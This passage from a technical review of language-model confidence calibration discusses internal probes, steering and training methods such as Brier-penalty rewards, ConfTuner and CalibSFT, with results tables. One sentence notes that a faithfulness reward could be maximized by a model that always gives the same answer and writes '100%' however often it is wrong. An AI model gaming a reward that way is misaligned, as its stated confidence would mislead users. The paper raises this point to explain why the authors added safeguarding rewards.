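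A further experiment used the accuracy probe to decide how far to steer on each question. If the probe estimated a 30% chance of success, the researchers chose the steering strength that usually produced a stated confidence of 30%. On maths problems, this reduced the base Qwen model's ECE from 0.36 to 0.11 and the base Mistral model's from 0.35 to 0.03. The models therefore contained information about their accuracy that could be used to calibrate stated confidence. But the researchers supplied the connection between accuracy and the stated number, and they had to use graded answers to find the accuracy direction. Ordinary text prediction does not train the network to base its stated confidence on that direction.

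Miao and Ungar also report that a model's internal directions for confidence and accuracy align less well when it is asked to solve a problem and rate its confidence together. They computed each direction as the difference between the average activations for high and low values. The cosine between the two directions reached 0.26 when the model only rated its confidence, but fell as low as −0.63 when the prompt asked for both tasks. They call this reasoning contamination, and suggest that the effort of solving a hard problem gets mistaken for a sign of confidence.

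The name doesn't fit the experiment well, because the combined prompt asks for the rating before the solution, and the activations come from the end of the prompt, before the model has written any reasoning. Something about the combined request other than the reasoning itself must have changed the directions. In the same model, two reasonable ways of finding the directions gave cosines of under 0.04 and of 0.26, so the earlier finding that the directions are orthogonal depends partly on the method.

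### What an outside observer can recover

A probe that predicts a model's accuracy may be detecting how hard the question is, which any competent model could infer from the text, rather than the model's evaluation of its own answer. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) proposes that, in such cases, a model has privileged access to its own state only if its reports about that state are more accurate than the guesses of another model that sees the same text.

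Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, applied a similar standard to probes. For three tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, they predicted whether each model would answer a question correctly, using either its own activations on the question or another model's. Over full test sets, the other model's activations usually predicted correctness about as well, probably because the models mostly succeed and fail on the same questions. They agreed on about 80% of the factual ones. On questions where one model succeeded and the other failed, a model's own activations had a predictive advantage of about 5% for factual questions and none for mathematical ones.

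So models have some private information, at least about facts, but it is a small part of what such probes detect. Miao and Ungar did not make this comparison, and much of their correlation of 0.80 could reflect difficulty that another model would also recognise. If so, the signal would still be of some use to a model that reported it, but it would be a poorer guide to the particular gaps in that model's knowledge.

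In *Read Your Own Mind*, Podolak and Verma (2025) asked DeepSeek-R1-32B, a post-trained reasoning model, 270 questions and varied how long it reasoned before stating an answer and a confidence. The AUROC of its stated confidence rose from 0.56, hardly better than chance, with no reasoning to 0.80 with up to 500 tokens of reasoning.

On factual questions, 200 tokens of reasoning raised the AUROC from 0.66 to 0.84 but accuracy only from 51% to 53%, so better answers can't explain all of the improvement. Podolak and Verma suggest that writing out alternative answers gives the model information about its own uncertainty, much as repeated sampling gives an experimenter that information.

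Podolak and Verma then gave DeepSeek's reasoning, without the final answer or confidence, to GPT-4o-mini, which listed the answers mentioned and estimated how likely DeepSeek was to settle on each. They treated a more even spread of probabilities as greater uncertainty. With the longest reasoning, this measure identified DeepSeek's errors with an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.85 for DeepSeek's stated confidence. They conclude that DeepSeek has no hidden estimate of its uncertainty that it can draw on directly.

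The near-tie shows that an outsider who reads the model's reasoning can judge correctness about as well as the model can. But the two may still use different information, because their scores had a correlation of only 0.57 and so often differed on individual answers.

The reasoning may also contain the internal estimate that the experiment was meant to exclude. The instructions told DeepSeek to keep reassessing its confidence as it reasoned, and in a published example it writes that its confidence is high and gives reasons. An internal estimate could have prompted those remarks or determined when the model raised a rival answer. A reader that used these cues would be recovering the model's self-evaluation from its text. The poor result without reasoning shows that the stated number made little use of an internal estimate, but the model may still have had one.

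### Existence, use and scale

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) takes the stored signal, the orthogonal directions and the overconfidence circuit together as evidence of a readout failure, in which the network has the right information but doesn't express it in its stated confidence. This fairly describes some of these results. But stated confidence can be wrong because the network has no estimate of its accuracy, because its words don't draw on the estimate, or because they draw on it but put it on the wrong scale. The studies provide different evidence about these possibilities.

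Probes find an internal estimate of correctness in both base and tuned models, although other models could supply much of the same information. The estimate is far from complete, as the 0.66 result for Gemma 4 shows, so even a perfect readout of it would miss many errors.

It is less clear whether stated confidence uses the internal estimate of correctness. The steering and swap experiments show that tuned models draw their stated confidence from a signal formed before the model is asked for it. That signal has some connection with correctness, since Gemma 3's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.71, but much of it seems to reflect how strongly the model favors its answer. For base models, the only direct evidence is Miao and Ungar's geometric result, which suggests but doesn't prove that stated confidence makes little use of the accuracy estimate. Searching the training data for influential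 documents, as TracVC does, can't settle the question either, because it doesn't show what the network computes.

If one estimate governed everything a model did, its words and actions should agree. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, found that they often don't. They told seven tuned models to use a reliable search tool if they were unsure of an answer. For most of the models, stated confidence was only moderately related to whether they searched, and for a Mistral model, it was practically unrelated. Kumaran found much better agreement in the closely related choice of whether to show an answer or withhold it.

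A model's actions can reveal some self-knowledge even when it doesn't state its confidence. The research report *Do frontier LLMs know what they know* describes a game in which a model either answers a question itself or passes it to a teammate. Most models tended to pass along questions they had earlier got wrong, but the correlation between passing and having been wrong was never above 0.32, and clues such as question length explained part of that correlation. These results are consistent with a real internal estimate of correctness that only weakly influences behaviour.

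Errors of scale are the easiest to repair, but ECE can't distinguish them from a failure to use the internal estimate. Suppose a model accurately estimates its chance of being correct as 0.9 on each of 100 easy questions and 0.3 on each of 100 hard ones. If it writes "94%" beside the easy answers and "88%" beside the hard ones, its ECE is 0.31. If it ignores the estimate and writes "92%" beside all of them, its ECE is 0.32. In the first case, the stated numbers have an AUROC of 0.81, the same as the internal estimate, and a user could correct them by reading "94%" as 90% and "88%" as 30%. In the second case, the AUROC is 0.5, and no such correction would separate the easy answers from the hard ones.

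By steering their circuit, Zhao and colleagues reduced the ECE of Llama-3.2-3B's stated confidence from 0.57 to 0.02 on PopQA, a set of factual questions. Fitting a curve that converted the stated numbers into observed accuracy lowered the ECE further, to 0.008, without changing the network. When they increased the steering strength from 0.5 to 0.6, the ECE fell from 0.06 to 0.02, but the Brier score worsened from 0.146 to 0.161. The stronger steering probably brought the average confidence closer to the accuracy while making right and wrong answers harder to tell apart.

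The counter-position is therefore partly right, because tuned models do evaluate their own answers in some way and their stated confidence depends on that evaluation. The weak links these experiments found are still compatible with the argument about log loss. That argument holds that training on text prediction does not reward a model for matching its stated confidence to its own chance of being right, beyond whatever link between the two exists in the way people write. Fine-tuning a model to state accurate probabilities would reward that match directly, and would test how much of its internal estimate the model can learn to report.

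## Training the stated number against the truth

Training a model to predict text does not involve checking whether its answers are right. To train stated confidence directly, developers can give the model questions with known answers, let it answer and state its confidence as a number, and penalise that number according to whether the answer was right.

### Two penalties for the same number

If an answer has a 2/3 chance of being right and the model states confidence s, the expected Brier penalty is (s − 2/3)² + 2/9.

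| Stated confidence | Expected Brier penalty |
|---|---|
| 67% | 0.222 |
| 90% | 0.277 |
| 100% | 0.333 |

The model does best by writing "67%". Suppose it learns from text whose writers put "100%" beside such answers 70% of the time, "90%" 20% of the time and "67%" 10% of the time. One model copies these frequencies. Another writes "67%" 80% of the time, "100%" 10% of the time and "90%" 10% of the time.

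| Model | Average log loss on the text | Expected Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the writers | 0.80 | 0.311 |
| Mostly writes "67%" | 2.09 | 0.239 |

Log loss on this text favours the first model, and the Brier score favours the second.

### A first demonstration with arithmetic

GPT-3 was the first language model to learn to make calibrated statements about its own answers. In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained the 175-billion-parameter version on CalibratedMath, a set of 21 arithmetic tasks they wrote. The tasks include addition, rounding, finding remainders and naming a prime number below a given limit.

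*Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* uses arithmetic because GPT-3 and people find different things hard. GPT-3 did better than most people on a computer security quiz but much worse on problems like 2 × 3 × 7. Human doubts about arithmetic are therefore a poor guide to GPT-3's errors, and a model that copied those doubts would state the wrong confidence.

To make the training data, Lin and colleagues split each task by the number of digits and the number format, and had GPT-3 answer 100 questions of each kind. Its accuracy on each kind became the stated confidence for all 100 answers. If it got 19 right, all 100 examples ended with "Confidence: 19%", whether the answer was right or wrong. These labels are crude. They note that "10 × 10 = 100" could get a low number, because GPT-3 fails at most two-digit multiplication.

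Supervised fine-tuning on about 10,000 such examples changed GPT-3's training text but kept the same log loss. The confidence numbers in the new text were based on measurements of what GPT-3 could do, which no human writer of the original training text had made.

The training questions covered only addition, subtraction and similar tasks. One test set covered multiplication and division, and another had questions with several right answers. The table compares the stated number with the answer probability, a version of P(True) that Lin and colleagues fine-tuned on whether each answer was right, and a constant chosen to fit the training set. The calibration error is a variant of ECE with equal-sized bins.

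| Method | Several right answers: Brier score | Calibration error | Multiplication and division: Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated number, fine-tuned | 0.220 | 0.164 | 0.155 | 0.190 |
| Answer probability | 0.374 | 0.337 | 0.104 | 0.094 |
| P(True), fine-tuned | 0.337 | 0.384 | 0.117 | 0.071 |
| Constant | 0.341 | 0.311 | 0.153 | 0.085 |

The stated number clearly did best on questions with several right answers, but on multiplication and division it did worse than both token-based readings and no better than the constant. Lin and colleagues are therefore generous in saying that it generalised well to both sets. Even on the questions with several answers, the stated number was too low, because it didn't rise enough to match GPT-3's median accuracy across kinds of question, which went from 21% in training to 65% on that set.

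Those questions also show why an answer's probability can be a poor measure of confidence. Lin and colleagues distinguish uncertainty over the tokens used to express a claim from uncertainty over the claim itself. When someone says a vaccine will probably work, they are expressing doubt about the vaccine rather than their choice of words. A model asked for any whole number from 1 to 99 might give each one a probability of about 1%, even though any of them would be correct. Agreement between samples would be just as misleading, because the samples would differ and all be correct. A model that states its confidence as a number can still answer "99%" in this case.

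Fine-tuning probably taught GPT-3 to report a rough estimate of its accuracy that it already had, rather than giving it a new ability. With 50 labelled examples in the prompt and no fine-tuning, GPT-3 was almost as well calibrated as after training on thousands, even though 50 examples cover only a small part of CalibratedMath. However, this test used a weighted average of the five most likely tokens rather than a number GPT-3 had written.

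Simple clues to difficulty might explain some of the result. Lin and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the number of digits, the operation and the number format. Its Brier score was worse than GPT-3's on multiplication and division (0.177 against 0.127) but nearly equal on questions with several answers (0.297 against 0.290). GPT-3's own scores in this comparison differ from those in the table by up to 0.07, so small gaps are weak evidence of a real difference.

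### Scoring every number the model might write

Giving a hundred questions the same label wastes whatever the model can tell about each one. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, do without such labels. Let qᵢ be the probability that the model writes i%, and let y be 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Their loss is

Σ qᵢ (y − i/100)².

This is the average Brier penalty over all the numbers the model might write, as in the right-hand column of the comparison with log loss. If the answer has a chance η of being right, the expected loss is

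η(1 − η) + Σ qᵢ (i/100 − η)².

The second term is a weighted average of squared errors, and it is lowest when all the weight is on the smallest error. The model therefore does best by always writing the percentage nearest to η.

Li and colleagues trained three chat models on 2,000 questions from HotpotQA, with one answer per question. These questions typically require several steps of reasoning. The baselines included two earlier training methods, SaySelf and LACIE. SaySelf uses confidence values based on agreement among many samples, while LACIE uses pairs of responses to favour confident right answers and unconfident wrong ones. LACIE had the lower average error of the two on unseen datasets. The last five columns are averages over GSM8K, TriviaQA, StrategyQA and TruthfulQA, none of which were in the training data.

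| Model | HotpotQA ECE, before | After ConfTuner | Unseen ECE, before | After LACIE | After ConfTuner | Unseen AUROC, before | After ConfTuner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.65 |

The AUROC also rose, so the models learned to do more than write lower numbers. The effect extended to other wordings. When the trained Llama had to choose between "high", "medium" and "low", its AUROC averaged 0.65 over all five datasets, up from 0.57 before training. A proper scoring rule determines the optimum but doesn't guarantee that training reaches it, as Qwen's error of 0.42 on HotpotQA illustrates.

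In another experiment, Li and colleagues trained Llama to rate answers written by GPT-4o. Its ratings had a lower average ECE than GPT-4o's own (0.10 against 0.16) and a slightly higher AUROC (0.63 against 0.59). Llama has no access to GPT-4o's internal state, so much of what this training teaches may be how to judge the difficulty of a question or the plausibility of an answer. Ashuach and colleagues found the same when they predicted one model's accuracy from another model's activations.

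### Scoring the reader's forecast

A paragraph can make a dozen claims, so a single percentage can't express the model's confidence in each of them. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) therefore have a reader use the model's paragraph to assign probabilities to the possible answers to a related question. The model's reward is the logarithm of the probability that the reader gave to the right answer.

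Suppose a clinical note leads a doctor to put 60% on condition A and 40% on condition B. The penalty is 0.51 if the patient has A and 0.92 if the patient has B. This is the same log loss used in pretraining, but it scores a forecast about the patient instead of a prediction of the next token in a text, so it rewards wording that leads to accurate forecasts instead of rewarding imitation.

Band and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B in two stages, using questions from TriviaQA. They first sampled many paragraphs per topic and had another language model merge them into a summary with the frequency of each claim. Fine-tuning on these summaries taught Llama to write phrases like "I estimate a 30% chance". They then used reinforcement learning, with smaller trained models in the role of the reader. The main baseline also used reinforcement learning on TriviaQA questions but rewarded only correctness.

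Readers' forecasts were much better calibrated, and at least as accurate, when based on the trained model's paragraphs rather than the baseline's. This held for human readers on TriviaQA and simulated readers on science and biomedical questions. All were told to ignore what they already knew, so the test shows what the text conveyed. The model's calibration also carried over to writing biographies of 500 people, a task it wasn't trained on. Some of the gain in accuracy there came from vaguer claims, which are easier to get right.

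The second stage improved both calibration and accuracy over the first. Band and colleagues had set the confidence phrases in the first stage using only the model's own samples, so rewards based on the truth produced gains that agreement among samples had not.

### One reward for the answer and the number

Reasoning models usually learn from a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, which gives them no reason to admit a guess. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract the Brier penalty for the stated confidence from that reward. An answer with a chance p of being right, and a stated confidence that matches, then has an expected reward of

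p − p(1 − p) = p².

Because p² rises with p, the model should still look for the answer most likely to be right. Log loss would not work in place of the Brier penalty. A calibrated answer with a 50% chance of being right would then earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, so the model could do better by giving an answer it knows to be wrong and writing "0%", which earns 0. Damani and colleagues prove that any bounded proper scoring rule works if it is suitably weighted against the reward for correctness.

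They started from the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, with no earlier post-training, and trained it on 20,000 HotpotQA questions.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Six other datasets: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 40% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for correctness | 63% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 54% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness and Brier penalty | 62% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

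With a reward for correctness alone, the ECE equals the share of wrong answers and the AUROC is 0.50, on HotpotQA and elsewhere. A model that wrote "100%" beside every answer would get the same ECE and AUROC. Adding the Brier penalty changed these results with almost no loss of accuracy.

The ECE of 0.03 probably overstates how well the method calibrates confidence. Damani and colleagues had removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the HotpotQA questions, so the model could lower its confidence whenever evidence was visibly missing. The other datasets lack that cue and cover subjects, such as science and trivia, that differ from the training questions. The ECE on those datasets was 0.21, still about half the base model's.

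### The truth or the model's own agreement

Training can also aim for faithfulness, which means that the stated number matches how often the model's sampled answers agree. Suppose a model gives the same answer in 90% of its samples but is right only 60% of the time. Training for faithfulness should teach it to write "90%", while training against the truth would teach it to write "60%". Training for faithfulness doesn't require an answer key, though most methods use one at some stage.

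In *Uncertainty Distillation*, Hager, Mueller and colleagues (2025) combined the two aims. They sampled 100 answers to each question, measured how often each answer appeared, and used the answer key to fit a rising curve that converts this frequency into observed accuracy. That accuracy determined which of five phrases, from "very low confidence" to "very high confidence", the model learned to add to its answer.

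They tested two chat models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, on MMLU and on SocialIQA, a set of questions about social situations. The trained phrases had AUROCs of 0.63 to 0.78, compared with 0.54 to 0.59 when the untrained models chose a phrase. Training also lowered accuracy somewhat. The smaller model, Llama 3.2 3B, got 53% of MMLU right after training and 61% when only prompted. Each model was tested on the same dataset it was trained on, so these results don't show whether the training transfers to other datasets.

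Without the curve, Llama's AUROC on SocialIQA was 0.680 instead of 0.784. A rising curve can't reverse the order of two values, so the difference probably comes from how the values are divided among the five phrases. If agreement is above 80% on most questions, both right and wrong answers get "very high confidence". As one would expect, the curve made no difference for a model whose agreement was already well calibrated.

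A 2026 experiment on Gemma 3 4B shows how easily this kind of training can fail. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* describes a preregistered plan to train the model using ten samples per question. The target confidence rose from 5% if none of the ten was right to 95% if all were. The paper describes these targets as coming from the model's own samples, but counting the right ones requires an answer key.

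Under the plan, training used only questions whose most common answer was right, so that the model would not learn errors. This left 1,107 of 2,000 questions, nearly all with targets near 95%, so the model saw almost no examples of low confidence. Its AUROC on new TriviaQA questions fell from 0.554 to 0.509, and its accuracy fell by almost 8 points.

In a follow-up outside the registered plan, the experimenter trained on all 2,000 questions, and the AUROC rose to 0.774. A control trained on the same targets in random order stayed at 0.501, so the gain depended on matching the targets to their questions. But the model now wrote either "5%" or "95%" beside almost every answer. Of the answers marked "95%", 77% were right, and so were 22% of those marked "5%", giving an ECE of about 0.18.

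Most targets were at one extreme because Gemma usually got all ten samples right or all ten wrong. Log loss may have made the problem worse. Suppose the model can tell only that a question has a 60% chance of a "95%" target and a 40% chance of a "5%" target. Log loss trains it to give the two numbers those probabilities, so software that always picks the most likely number prints "95%". A Brier penalty like ConfTuner's would be lowest for a number near 59%.

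*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct attempt to train faithfulness. The models write a confidence value for each sentence, and the main reward depends on how closely that value matches the agreement among samples. Smaller rewards cover accuracy, calibration against the truth, and format. For the metacognitive feedback, the model also predicts how faithful its numbers are, and responses with above-average faithfulness count for more in training if that prediction is accurate.

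After training on 2,000 PopQA questions, they measured faithfulness on ten datasets, using a score on which 1 is perfect.

| Model | Before | Same rewards, no metacognitive feedback | With metacognitive feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.83 |

The gains were similar on mathematics and factual questions, and stayed similar when the training questions came from other datasets. But a faithful number can still be inaccurate. With metacognitive feedback, Llama's accuracy was 41%, and its own confidence, as measured by its samples, had a Brier score of 0.26. That is worse than the 0.24 it would have scored with a constant confidence of 41%. Qwen's own confidence was more useful, with a Brier score of 0.19, compared with about 0.25 for a constant.

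Unlike a reward based on the truth, a faithfulness reward can also be maximized by a model that gives the same answer every time and writes "100%", however often it is wrong. The rewards for accuracy and calibration help to prevent this, which is a good reason for Liu and colleagues to include them.

### Reasoning models that rarely write a low number

Rewards can only strengthen what a model already does at least occasionally. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled answers from three open-weight reasoning models and found that fewer than 5% of responses stated a confidence below 50%. Even wrong answers mostly came with high stated confidence.

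Wang and colleagues prove that this slows learning. If the model writes a number with probability π, the push that training gives to that number is

π × (its expected reward − the average expected reward).

Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the model writes "95%" 99 times in 100 and "30%" once. With the Brier penalty, the push towards "30%" is 0.004. If the model wrote the two numbers equally often, the push would be 0.106, about 25 times as strong.

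Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning. The confidence target for each response is the average of the model's success rate on the question and the outcome for that response (1 if correct, 0 if wrong), and every target value appears equally often. The model learns confidence from all responses but reasoning only from the correct ones. This avoids the dilemma in the Gemma experiment, where leaving out wrong answers removed the examples of low confidence.

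The table shows results for Qwen3-8B. All the training used mathematics problems, and the other subjects include trivia, reading comprehension and general reasoning.

| Training | Mathematics: ECE | AUROC | Other subjects: ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| Reward for correctness | 0.32 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| CalibSFT only | 0.14 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.61 |
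| Correctness and Brier penalty | 0.14 | 0.82 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| CalibSFT, then correctness and Brier penalty | 0.09 | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.71 |

CalibSFT also improved both measures when Wang and colleagues combined it with four other kinds of confidence training. On subjects other than mathematics, though, the training mostly corrected the overall level of confidence. The ECE fell from 0.47 to 0.18, while the AUROC rose only from 0.66 to 0.71. CalibSFT alone nearly halved the ECE on these subjects but made the ranking worse. A model can learn from mathematics that it is generally too confident without learning which of its trivia answers are wrong.

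ECE can also fall on a new subject for reasons unrelated to confidence. In *REHEARSE*, Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) changed only the prompt. Four chat models first played a game of 50 TruthfulQA questions that scored their stated confidence, so that "99%" earned 60 points on a right answer and lost 187 on a wrong one. They then added the record of the game to the prompt for questions from three other datasets, along with an instruction to think step by step.

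Average ECE fell from 0.311 to 0.130. The instruction alone lowered it to 0.166, and the game alone lowered it only to 0.279. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 14 points, almost exactly as much as it lowered the ECE, so the models may have become better calibrated mainly by being right more often. Higher accuracy can't explain the results of Damani and colleagues or Wang and colleagues on new subjects, where accuracy rose by 3 points or less.

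### What success implies about pretraining

If the argument about log loss is right, a base model's stated confidence should improve once the training signal depends on whether its answers are correct. It did in the experiment by Damani and colleagues. Log loss can provide this signal as long as what it scores depends on the truth. Lin and colleagues used it on text with measured accuracies, and Band and colleagues used it on readers' forecasts.

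Training against the truth would correct bad numbers from any source, including a noisy internal estimate or a reward model that gives confident wording higher scores, so its success doesn't show that the original numbers came from imitating human writers. It also doesn't show that the base model already had a good estimate of its own accuracy, because training on 20,000 questions could have taught it to make one. GPT-3's results with 50 examples in the prompt are better evidence that the estimate already existed, at least for arithmetic.

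The changes in AUROC are more informative about the rival view, on which stated confidence is a readout of a real self-evaluation. On unfamiliar datasets, training raised the AUROC from 0.54 to 0.68 in the base Qwen model and from 0.52 to 0.65 in Ministral. If only the scale had been wrong, training would have lowered the ECE without changing the AUROC. Before training, then, those models' numbers either made little use of what the network could compute about its answers or lost most of that information by rounding to a few common values.
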